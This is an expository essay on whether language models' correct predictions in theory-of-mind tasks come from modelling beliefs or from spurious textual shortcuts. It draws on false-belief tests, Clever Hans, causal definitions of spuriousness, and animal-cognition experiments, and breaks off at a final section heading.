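# Spurious correlation and understanding in language models' predictions of social outcomes

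## Two explanations for a correct social prediction

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. They can often also predict what the people in a short story will do, think or feel. Psychologists attribute this skill in humans to an understanding of other minds, but researchers disagree about whether the same explanation holds for language models. A model may infer what the people in the story believe and want and base its prediction on that, or it may rely on features of the text that happen to correlate with the right answer.

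Two invented stories illustrate the difference. In the first, Maya puts a letter in a drawer and leaves the room. While she is away, Tom moves the letter to a bag. Maya comes back for her letter, and the model has to predict where she will look. In the second, Lee apologises to Dana for letting her down, and the model has to predict whether she forgives him.

Maya's story has one right answer, the drawer, because she has no way of knowing about the bag. Dana's response depends on what Lee did and whether she thinks he means it. Sensible readers can predict different responses, so researchers score such predictions against the answers people give.

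### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. Questions like the one about Dana test it by asking about feelings and reactions. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, nearly two thousand such multiple-choice questions. In one, Aubrey earns money by babysitting Tracy's children over the summer, and the model must choose what Tracy will want to do next. The correct answer was to let Aubrey know that Tracy appreciates her, but GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might want to do. Its best overall score was 55%, more than 30 percentage points below the human score.

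Maya's story is a false-belief task, in which a character misses a change and the test-taker must say what the character thinks or will do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, retell the classic version, in which Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and Anne puts it under the couch while Sally is out. A child who says that the sandwich is under the couch but that Sally will look on the table has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts, which psychologists take as a strong sign of theory of mind.

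A single false-belief story is a weak test, though. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) points out that anyone who assumes the character will be mistaken can pass it. Partly for this reason, that paper's test adds a comprehension question to each story. But asking where the letter really is would not detect the assumption, since a system could correctly answer that the letter is in the bag and still assume that Maya is mistaken.

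A true-belief control does catch it. The story is the same except that Maya watches Tom move the letter, so the right answer is now the bag. A rule that always names the drawer passes the false-belief story but fails the control, and a rule that always names the letter's latest location does the reverse. In some of the tests by Sap and colleagues, GPT-3 did better on true-belief questions with a few worked examples in its prompt, apparently because it defaulted to the object's latest location.

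### Reading off a model's answer

The obvious way to get an answer is to let the model write one and check whether it names the drawer. Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities can also stop the text just before the answer, at "Maya goes to get the letter from the", and compare how likely the model makes each continuation:

log odds = log p(drawer) − log p(bag)

If the model gives "drawer" a probability of 0.6 and "bag" 0.15, the drawer is four times as likely, so the base-2 log odds are 2. Zero means no preference, and negative values favour the bag. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, count a value above 0 as correct for a false-belief story and 0 or below as correct for the control.

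Log odds can show an effect that doesn't change the written answer. Suppose they fall from 3 to 1 when Maya watches the move. The model still favours the drawer, which is now wrong, but what Maya saw has had some effect on its prediction. Researchers therefore distinguish sensitivity (whether the log odds shift in the right direction) from accuracy (whether they have the correct sign).

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used this measure on 192 passages that they wrote themselves so that the passages could not have been in GPT-3's training data. The passages come from 12 scenarios about a moved object. Each mentions both locations twice, in an order that varies independently of what the character saw. GPT-3 scored 74.5% by log odds and 73.4% when it generated the word itself, so the choice of measure made little difference here. People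 scored 82.7%, but this figure covers only 613 of 1,156 participants because many failed the attention checks. When the researchers included the excluded participants and counted every answer that named one of the two locations, human accuracy fell to 73.1%.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the same passages on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Fourteen were sensitive to what the character knew. The best again reached 74.5%, and the average was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The sample left out the leading closed models, which do much better on simple items. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, which are no longer new, made no errors on short stories in which an observer sees one of two people paint an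 object. So with capable models, the harder problem is working out what passing such a test shows.

### What could produce a pass

One explanation is that the system has a mental-state model, an internal representation of what a person believes and wants, which it uses to predict what the person will do. For Maya, this model would include something equivalent to "she believes the letter is in the drawer", stored separately from the fact that the letter is in the bag. For Dana, it might include her belief that Lee is sorry and her wish to stay friends with him.

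The rival explanation is a shortcut, a rule that gets answers right by relying on a spurious correlation. A correlation is spurious, in this sense, when the feature goes with the right answer without coming from what makes the answer right. Perhaps the first location mentioned is usually the correct one in stories like Maya's. Perhaps apologies in fiction mostly come just before reconciliations. (A reliable rule such as "people look where they last saw the object" fits neither description, since it mentions no mental states and yet is no accident of the text.)

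*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found several popular theory-of-mind benchmarks prone to such shortcuts. Rivière and colleagues showed how much a single verb can matter when they tested two families of open models before any instruction training. Only the two larger Olmo2 models beat chance on false-belief stories, and only when the last sentence had the form "Maya thinks the letter is in the". With "Maya looks for the letter in the", they did worse than chance. The word "thinks" also pushed answers towards the drawer in true-belief stories, where the drawer is wrong. Later training improved the larger model's answers to the "looks for" version, but a false-belief score from the "thinks" version alone would have overstated both models' ability. In their 2026 comparison, Trott and colleagues found that people lean the same way when they read "thinks", probably because English speakers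 often use the word when they doubt what follows. The word is therefore a real cue to what a speaker means, but it gives no information about what Maya saw.

Hu and colleagues use a robot to explain how something can pass a test without the ability that the test measures in people. Psychologists test for self-recognition by putting a red dot on an animal's or child's forehead, showing it a mirror, and seeing whether it touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but we could still reasonably think that it does not recognise itself and that the test works for children. The 2023 dispute over whether GPT models had theory of mind was about much the same distinction, between matching people's answers and computing them as people do.

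### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered this problem in the early 1900s with Hans, a horse owned by a German mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and seemed to add, read, spell and know the calendar. A commission looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the experiments that followed.

Pfungst began by asking Hans questions whose answers nobody present knew. When the questioner knew which numeral was on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When only Hans could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total.

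Hans was evidently getting help, and tests with blinders showed that it came through his eyes. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort could not explain the failures. With smaller blinders, it was often unclear whether he had peered over the edge, and observers who counted those doubtful trials as "not seen" had concluded that he needed no visual signal.

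The questioners signaled the answer through movements they did not know they were making. They leaned forward slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but kept still until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

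### Two questions about correlation and causation

People ask whether a language model's success is "just correlation", as they might have asked about Hans. The phrase conflates a question about the world of the story with a question about the evidence.

A cue in a story may help cause the outcome or merely accompany it. Maya will look in the drawer partly because she was absent during the move, not because the text mentions the drawer before the bag. Seeing that Lee is sorry may lead Dana to forgive him, whereas a cheerful tone in the narration only tends to accompany forgiveness.

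What the evidence can show depends on whether researchers only observed the model or also changed something and watched what followed. Test scores are observations, and so are the results of decoding, in which researchers train a small classifier to read some property, such as what Maya believes, from the numbers that the model computes internally. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limits of observation with models that refuse harmful requests. If a classifier can tell from a layer's internal numbers whether the model will refuse, that information is present in the layer, but something earlier in the computation could be producing both the numbers and the refusal. To show that the numbers affect refusal, researchers have to alter them and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Even then, the finding covers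 only the conditions tested and does not establish that this is the only mechanism behind refusal.

Steele and colleagues made a change of this kind. They gave a model a story in which Anna believes the cup is blue and asked what Anna thinks, and the model answered "blue". They then copied a small part of the model's internal state from a story about red into the story about blue, changing nothing else, and the answer became "red". This is causal evidence about where the model stores the colour, but weaker evidence that it represents a belief as such, because altering the same part shifted answers about the cup's real colour just as strongly.

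Hans shows why the two questions need separate answers. Pfungst had excellent causal evidence that the questioner's head jerk made Hans stop tapping. But the jerk has nothing to do with why 3 and 4 make 7, and it coincided with the right answer only when the questioner knew that answer. An experiment can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a system depends on a cue, even when that cue is spurious.

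### When a result favours one explanation

A test result favours one explanation over another only if the two predict different results. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: take the probability of the result if the model has a mental-state model, and divide it by the probability of the same result if the model uses a shortcut. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

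If a mental-state model and a shortcut would each pass a test with probability 0.95, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a pass doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, and neither would a thousand more passes of the same kind. If the mental-state model would pass with probability 0.9 and the shortcut with probability 0.1, a pass multiplies the odds in favor of the mental-state model by nine, and a failure divides them by nine. Someone who started with odds of one to four for the mental-state model, a 20% chance, would move to nine to four, or about 69%, after a pass.

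Hans's 98% success rate when the questioner knew the number did not show whether he was reading or watching heads, because a horse doing either would do well. Hiding the card from everyone but Hans made the two explanations predict different results. A horse that could read should still be right about 98% of the time, while a horse that watched heads would have to guess, and Pfungst put the success rate from luck at 10% at most. On those figures, a single wrong answer is at least 45 times as likely from a horse that watched heads as from one that could read (0.90 divided by 0.02).

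Two results with ratios of nine to one combine to give 81 to one only if they are independent given each explanation. The 192 passages come from 12 scenarios, and a shortcut that works on one version of a scenario may well work on the others. A high score on many similar items can therefore be much weaker evidence than the same score on as many independent items.

A model could also be using any of several shortcuts, which lead to different predictions. In an example passage from Trott and colleagues in 2022, the main character, Sean, leaves the room in both versions, but in the true-belief control he leaves only after watching Anna move his book. A rule that names the original location whenever a character leaves would fail that control. A rule that responds to the words "while he is away" would pass both versions, so the pair of stories has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between understanding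 and that rule. Joshi and colleagues compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up.

To distinguish the two explanations in Maya's case, a test could use a story in which she is away during the move but Tom phones to tell her about it. A system that tracks her belief should answer "bag", while a rule based on her absence would still give "drawer". In Dana's case, Lee could say sorry and Dana could then overhear him joking that he did not mean it. A rule based on the word "sorry" would still predict forgiveness, but a system that represents what Dana now believes about Lee should give forgiveness a much lower probability.

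## What makes a correlation spurious

To decide whether a feature comes from what makes the answer right, researchers first need an account of what does make it right. They often write this as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first can change the second. For Maya's letter, the graph is short:

what Maya perceives → what she believes → where she looks ← what she wants

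If Maya had watched Tom, her belief would be different and she would look in the bag. If she had wanted a sandwich, she would look in the kitchen.

The order in which the text mentions the two places does not affect where Maya looks. A writer could begin "An empty bag hung by the door when Maya put her letter in the drawer", and Maya would still look in the drawer. But the order and the right answer can be correlated across a collection of stories, because the writers' habits affect both. Most writers tell events in the order they happened, so they mention the original location first. If they also write mostly about characters who don't see the object being moved, the first place mentioned will usually be the right answer.

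### Ninety stories out of a hundred

Suppose a researcher collects 100 stories about a drawer and a bag. Each place comes first in half of them, and whichever comes first is the right answer 90% of the time. The rule "name the first place" therefore scores 90%, and

P(answer is drawer | drawer comes first) = 0.9

Now the researcher flips a coin for each story and rewrites it so that the coin decides which place comes first, leaving the events alone. Among the 90 stories where the rule worked, about half now have the places the other way round, so it gets 45 right. Among the 10 where it failed, the coin rescues about 5. The rule's score falls to 50%, the same as guessing. In the notation of causal inference, "do" marks a feature that someone has set independently:

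P(answer is drawer | do(drawer comes first)) = 0.5

A system that tracks Maya's belief would score the same before and after the rewriting. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this property a formal definition. If X(z) is the story told with order z, and f is the system's prediction, then the system is counterfactually invariant to order when

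f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of orders z and z′

The rule "name the first place" breaks this condition in all 100 stories, including the 90 that it gets right.

A feature can also matter without correlating with the answer. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, demonstrates this with restaurant reviews that combine "is" or "isn't" with a good or bad adjective. If all four combinations are equally common, neither part alone predicts whether the review is positive, yet changing either part reverses its meaning. Whether Maya watched the move can matter in the same way. If the letter starts in the drawer in half the stories and in the bag in the other half, and Maya watches half the moves of each kind, then knowing only that she watched leaves "drawer" and "bag" equally likely, but changing whether she watched would change the right answer in every story.

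### Memorised answers, base rates and irrelevant causes

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can also make a score misleadingly high. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) cites credible evidence that some public benchmark questions are in training data. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which treats contamination separately from shortcuts, cites work in which models did better on public maths questions than on equivalent unpublished ones.

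A memorised answer helps a model only on items it has seen, whereas a shortcut works on any new story with the same pattern. Writing new stories, as Trott and colleagues did, therefore protects against contamination but not against shortcuts, unless the writers also vary the cue.

A base rate is how common an answer is overall. If "drawer" is the right answer to 70 of 100 questions, a system can score 70% by always saying "drawer", without reading the stories. Changing the order of mention would not lower its score, but reducing the proportion of "drawer" answers would. Veitch and colleagues exclude changes in the proportion of answers from their analysis because these affect accuracy even when there is no spurious link. A base rate can also be part of a sensible prediction. If people forgive most apologies like Lee's, that is a reasonable starting point for predicting what Dana will do,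 provided the prediction changes when she overhears him joking that he didn't mean it.

Some features cause something other than what the question asks about. Tom may have moved the letter because he wanted a tidy desk. His wish explains why the letter is in the bag, but Maya doesn't know about it, so it doesn't affect where she looks. Similarly, a system that answers "Where will Maya look?" with the letter's latest location has relied on a fact that answers a different question, "Where is the letter?"

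### Where the cues come from

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a simple model of how people introduce cues without meaning to. Applied to Maya, it starts with a balanced supply of story ideas. The writer discards some of those in which the first place is the wrong answer, perhaps because a story where Maya sees everything seems pointless. If the writer discards each of these with probability r, the first place is right in the following share of the stories that remain:

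share = 1 / (2 − r)

When r = 0, the share is one half. To reach 90%, the writer has to discard eight out of every nine counterexamples. Collecting more stories from the same writer doesn't change the expected share, which depends on r. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the result for many kinds of bias, not that people work this way.

Templates, which generate many stories by filling names and objects into a fixed outline, can build the same cue into every item. In *OpenToM*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticise a story from ToMi, an earlier dataset built from templates. Oliver leaves the dining room, Logan moves some stockings from a drawer to a crate, and the question is where Oliver will look for them. Answering "the drawer" assumes that Oliver had noticed the stockings and could no longer see into the room, but the story establishes neither. A model could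 get many such items right by learning that anyone who leaves a room doesn't know what happens there afterwards.

Cues can also come from a model's training text. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, define reporting bias as people's tendency not to state the obvious. They compared the colours that people attribute to 521 common objects with the colours that text and language models associate with them. The models' associations were closer to the inaccurate ones in the text than to human perception. News coverage is similarly skewed. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which are mentioned far more often than motorcycle crashes even though motorcycle crashes may be more common. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), this emphasis on rare and newsworthy events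 makes it harder for models to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

Writing about social events probably has the same bias. Few people would bother to write that someone looked for her letter where she had left it and found it there. People are more likely to write about a search when something has gone wrong, so searching and mistaken beliefs may be more strongly correlated in text than in life.

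Larger models may partly escape the problem. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, about typical colours and concluded that very large models can overcome some biases that come from words appearing near each other. However, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) suggests that, for models that combine images and text, more data and larger models alone do not improve the kinds of reasoning that captions leave out. The paper acknowledges that this trend could fail at much larger scales.

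Training to predict the next word adjusts the model to give the actual next word a higher probability. The model can use any feature that helps, whether it causes the outcome or is only correlated with it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one training finds. In the 100 stories, both order and belief would help a model predict "drawer". Belief would help more, because it also predicts the ten exceptions correctly, but order may be easier to learn.

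*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) gives an example from outside social prediction. Language models relied on links between a sentence's grammatical structure and its subject area, and they did worse when those links no longer held. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative because its authors could not confirm that those models had trained on the data containing the links.

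### The rubber duck in the backpack

OpenToM applies a causal graph to predictions about feelings. Each of its 696 stories has a "mover", who moves an object, and an "observer", who may or may not see the move. In one, Sam loves a rubber duck, but Amy thinks he hates it. Amy is considerate, so she puts the duck in her own backpack to keep it away from him. Sam sees her do it, and the model has to classify his attitude to her action as positive, neutral or negative.

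Amy's intention comes from her personality and preferences and, in some stories, from what she thinks Sam likes. Sam can't see any of that. He knows only what he likes and what she did:

Amy's intention → Amy's action → Sam's attitude ← Sam's preference

The right answer is therefore the attitude that maximises

P(attitude | do(action), Sam's preference)

Here do(action) means taking the action as given, whatever Amy's reasons for it. Sam has just watched someone take his favourite duck, so his attitude is probably negative.

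Xu and colleagues identify two ways a model could answer such questions correctly for the wrong reason. It could predict that Sam will be pleased whenever Amy's intention is kind, or whenever she is described as considerate. Both would often work in ordinary stories, because considerate people form kind plans and usually carry them out well.

Amy's mistake about the duck breaks both links, because a considerate person acting on a kind plan now upsets Sam. In the stories, the mover's belief about the observer's preference is random, so considerate movers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If every considerate mover were mistaken, "considerate" would predict a negative attitude, and a model could use that as a new shortcut.

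The researchers also looked for wording that gave answers away, such as "gratitude", "smile" and "upset", or that overlapped heavily with the questions. They rewrote 17.8% of the draft stories by hand.

They tested several models in December 2023 and January 2024. GPT-4-Turbo did best on attitude questions, scoring 0.54 with a plain prompt, compared with 0.86 for people. These are macro-averaged F1 scores, which give each possible answer equal weight, so always choosing the most common answer scored only 0.17. Random guessing scored 0.33.

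GPT-4-Turbo's mistakes partly fit the personality shortcut. When it wrongly called a neutral attitude positive, the mover was considerate in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt. Only one of the three personalities in the stories is considerate, so the figure would be about a third if these mistakes were spread evenly across personalities. When it wrongly called a neutral attitude negative, the mover had one of the two unfriendly personalities in 76% to 82% of cases, not far above the two-thirds that an even spread would give.

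But personality influences intention, so the same mistakes could come from either cue. Changing "considerate" to "inconsiderate" and leaving the rest of the story alone would test more directly whether the word itself affects the answer.

### Does "spurious" depend on the task?

The graph for Sam also leaves out the opinions that real friends have of each other. If Sam knew that Amy was usually considerate, he might suspect a misunderstanding and mind less about the duck. Her personality would then affect his attitude through what he believes about her. Xu and colleagues similarly accept that her intention would matter a great deal if Sam found out about it. Whether a link is spurious therefore depends on which arrows belong in the graph, and people can disagree about that.

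A broader objection is that a model learns only correlations, so calling some of them spurious just expresses disapproval. Gardner and colleagues also nearly remove the distinction, but they do so by arguing that in language understanding, every correlation between a single simple feature and the answer is spurious. The word "amazing" usually goes with a positive film review, but it also appears in sarcastic and negated sentences, so a competent reader wouldn't rely on it alone. Gardner and colleagues call a task a "competency problem" if no single feature gives any information about the answer, so that a system has to combine features to do better than chance.

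Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the argument also applies to combinations of words. They describe a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the answer, but a model can memorise the pairs and then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs only moves the problem to longer phrases, and balancing every combination leaves nothing to learn. They add that people need default assumptions. Someone who receives a gift is usually happy, and a reader who refused to assume so would understand stories worse.

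Eisenstein asks what happens when someone changes a word in a text. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" usually doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Both words may correlate with praise in a set of reviews, but only "amazing" helps make the review positive.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) measures this with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the answer would change if the feature were different, when the feature and the answer are both present. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the answer, when both are absent. Both probabilities are zero for the order of the drawer and the bag. Lee's apology may well be necessary for Dana's forgiveness but not sufficient, since she might not believe him.

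Joshi, Pan and He call any feature spurious to the extent that it isn't sufficient, so their definition would include the apology. Under the definition used here, the apology is not spurious, because it helps cause the forgiveness. A system that predicts forgiveness whenever it finds the word "sorry" is still using a shortcut, because it relies on how often apologies in its data were sincere and ignores whether Dana believes this one.

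The distinction also affects how to read a failed test. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and check that the prediction stays the same. If the feature is necessary, the tester has to keep it and change the correct answer some other way, which may introduce new difficulties. Joshi, Pan and He tested RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, although one did not follow from the other. The model got 56.2% right on one set and 93.6% on another. The harder set also required grammatical knowledge that was rare in the training data, so the low score didn't measure reliance on shared words alone.

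Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found that only 12 explicitly used the causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise to new data (44%) or seemed irrelevant to the task (36%). Some did so because it was harmful or because a human would not use it. These definitions can conflict. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of the moon, so one helps to predict the other even though there is no causal link between them. Someone who only wants to forecast tides can reasonably use that correlation.

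Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the purpose, as the objection says, but the label is not arbitrary. Once researchers have fixed the question and the range of situations they care about, it is a matter of fact whether changing a feature would change the right answer. If the question is where Maya will look, changing the order of mention does not change the right answer, even though that order was useful in 90 of 100 stories.

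Dana's case is less clear because readers determine which answer counts as right. A cheerful tone has no effect on Dana, but it may lead readers to expect her to forgive Lee, in which case it helps determine the right answer. Whether tone is a spurious cue depends on whether the system is supposed to predict what Dana will do or what readers expect.

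## What it means to model another person's mind

Even a test free of spurious cues would not show how a model passes it. Suppose a language model still answers "drawer" for Maya when the order of mention, the wording and the proportion of each answer don't help predict the correct one. Some researchers would say that the model has theory of mind. Others would want to know how it reached the answer, and they disagree about which ways of reaching it count as theory of mind.

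### Three claims behind one phrase

Hu and colleagues separate three claims people make when they say a language model "has" theory of mind. The weakest is that it gives the same answers as people. A stronger claim is that it reaches them by the same computation. The strongest adds that this computation is theory-like, meaning that it relies on a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions and can also use it to infer beliefs and desires from actions. If the strongest claim is true of a language model, so are the other two.

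In symbols, let A be an action that someone observes and M the mental state that people infer from it. The language model infers M′ from the same action:

people: M = f(A)  model: M′ = f′(A)

Behaviour-matching requires only that M′ equals M. Computation-matching requires f′ to be the same as f.

The question of where Maya will look runs the causal model forwards. To run it backwards, suppose that she comes in and opens the bag first. An observer who knows that she was away during the move has to work out why. With some invented probabilities, Bayes' rule gives:

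| What might be true of Maya | Probability before | Chance she opens the bag first | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the letter and believes it is in the drawer | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| She wants the letter and believes it is in the bag | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| She wants her keys, which she keeps in the bag | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

The observer multiplies the first two numbers in each row and divides each product by their total, 0.20. The most probable explanation is now that Maya somehow found out about the move, though she may only want her keys. If she then pushes the keys aside and keeps searching, the third row loses most of its probability. A system that merely links "was away" with "drawer" has no model of how beliefs and goals lead to actions, so it cannot use her actions to infer what she believes or wants.

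Hu and colleagues use multiplication to explain why the computation might matter. Someone who asks whether a language model has learned to multiply may want to know whether it gives correct products, or whether it has learned the procedure that people use. A lookup table could give correct products without using that procedure. They concede that people sometimes use lookup tables too, such as the times tables they memorised at school.

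A robot that touches its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot matches children's behaviour in the mirror test, but almost nowhere else. If the dot is on somebody else's forehead, the robot still touches its own. One could therefore hope that matching people's behaviour across a wide enough range of situations would guarantee the right kind of computation.

### A machine with every answer written down

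In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block tried to show that no range of sensible replies is wide enough to prove that a machine is intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks make sense. They might make those remarks convincing by writing what one programmer's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence.

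The machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. We can't judge how well the man plays chess from these moves, even though they are brilliant.

Block's machine could never exist, because if a judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, its list would need 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) argues that no memorising machine could pass such a test, so a pass remains good evidence of intelligence. Block's claim is about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle, but the size of the list matters a great deal to someone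 testing an actual system.

There are too many stories even like Maya's for a model to store. A single outline with 50 possible names for the two characters, 200 objects and 100 containers yields 50 × 49 × 200 × 100 × 99 stories, or nearly five billion. A model that does well on freshly written stories is therefore not looking up whole answers, though it may still be using a shortcut.

Block also argues that an intelligent system need not work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. Calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". He argues that many ways of producing behaviour could count as intelligent, though some do not.

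Likewise, a language model could represent Maya's belief and use it to predict where she will search, but do so through a computation quite unlike a human one. It would fail computation-matching and still have a mental-state model in the sense used here. Hu and colleagues don't list this case separately, although it may be the most relevant one for systems built so differently from brains.

### Rules that mention no beliefs

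A system can also predict where Maya will search without using a shortcut or representing her belief. It could use a behaviour rule, a reliable generalisation from situations to actions that mentions no mental state, such as "people look where they last saw the object". The rule relies on a real cause, what Maya perceives, but skips the middle step in the causal graph, which runs from what she perceives to what she believes to where she looks. The rule still works when the order of mention or the narrator's tone changes.

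A behaviour rule does fail where its situation and the person's belief come apart. In the following stories, the letter starts in the drawer, which the text mentions first, and Tom moves it to the bag:

| Story | First place mentioned | Where she last saw it | Where she last saw it or heard it was | Where she believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya is away | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
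| Maya watches | drawer | bag | bag | bag |
| Maya is away, and Tom phones to tell her | drawer | drawer | bag | bag |
| Tom phones, but she thinks he is joking | drawer | drawer | bag | drawer |

The simple rule fails when there is a phone call, but adding "or heard it was" fixes it. The revised rule fails when she doesn't believe the caller, and a clause about callers who like to joke would fix it again. In Dana's case, "People forgive a friend who apologises and makes amends" is a decent rule, but it also needs a new clause once she overhears Lee laughing about his apology.

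Researchers who study chimpanzees have argued over this possibility for decades. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, illustrates the question with two chimpanzees, Al and Bert. Al may judge that Bert can see a predator because it is daylight, Bert's eyes are open and nothing blocks his view. If Al has theory of mind, he infers from those conditions a further fact, that Bert sees the predator, which explains why Bert runs. Otherwise, he may just expect animals in those conditions to run. Heyes stresses that an animal without theory of mind could still use abstract concepts and draw inferences, as long as its concepts refer to observable things such as posture.

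In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) apply the idea to experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a subordinate chimpanzee competes with a dominant one for food. The subordinate was less likely to go for the food when the dominant had watched an experimenter hide it. The subordinate may have understood what the dominant knew, but it could equally have expected a dominant that had faced the food during hiding to go after it. In one control, the experimenters replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. A subordinate would also pass this control if it followed a rule about which individual had been present.

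They argue more generally that an animal can only infer a mental state from something it observes, and a rule can refer to the same observation directly. They write that further controls of this type won't help because "control will chase control with no end in sight". Written stories have the same problem, because the text has to indicate somehow that Maya saw, heard or doubted something.

### The goggles test

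Heyes proposed an experiment to avoid this problem. A chimpanzee first tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for the colour of their rims, but she can see through only one pair. Before the test, she never sees anyone else wear either pair. Separately, she learns to choose the container that a trainer points to if that trainer was in the room when someone hid the food. In the critical trials, two trainers stay in the room, each wearing a different pair of goggles. If she follows the trainer who can see, she can't have learned to do so by watching how others behave in the goggles. The experimenter also doesn't consistently reward either choice, so she can't learn the answer during the test. Povinelli and Vonk suggested a version with a red and a blue bucket.

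Researchers have since run several versions, with mixed results. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues) recounts that 18-month-old infants who had worn an opaque blindfold expected a blindfolded adult to search in the wrong place, while infants who had worn a see-through one did not. Chimpanzees did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through visor over one in an opaque visor. But when competing for food, they chose to steal from behind an opaque screen rather than an identical-looking one that they had been able to see through.

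In their own study, published in 2019, Kano and colleagues combined the goggles test with a false-belief task. They gave 47 great apes close-up experience of a white barrier that was either opaque or see-through, though the two looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched the same video. A man saw an object go into one of two boxes and hid behind the barrier, and an ape-like character moved the object to the other box before taking it away. When the man came back and reached between the boxes, an eye tracker recorded where the apes looked for six seconds. The researchers scored each ape as

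(time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both boxes)

Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the original box, as if they expected the man to search there. Apes that had experienced it as see-through had no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033). But the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first, and only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box. Attempts to replicate findings from this video design with people have also mostly failed. The result is suggestive evidence that some apes use their own experience to work out what others can see, but the evidence would be much stronger if a larger study found the same pattern.

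The experiment does count against the original rule that people look where they last saw the object. Both groups of apes watched the man do the same things, so that rule cannot by itself explain why their expectations differed. Defenders of behaviour rules can say that the apes learned only whether the barrier blocks a line between eyes and objects, and then applied a rule they already had about blocked lines. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argued that Povinelli and Vonk's own proposal fails by the same criticism they made of earlier experiments. She recommended giving animals a chance to look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of asking them only to predict it.

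A language model cannot try on goggles, so a written version of the test has to describe what they do. The tester could invent an arbitrary signal, such as a keyring light that turns green when Maya's letter is in the bag, so that the model cannot copy earlier text about how people react to it. But the test would then lose the special feature of the original, learning from experience, because the model would learn the signal's meaning from a description.

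### One belief or eighty rules

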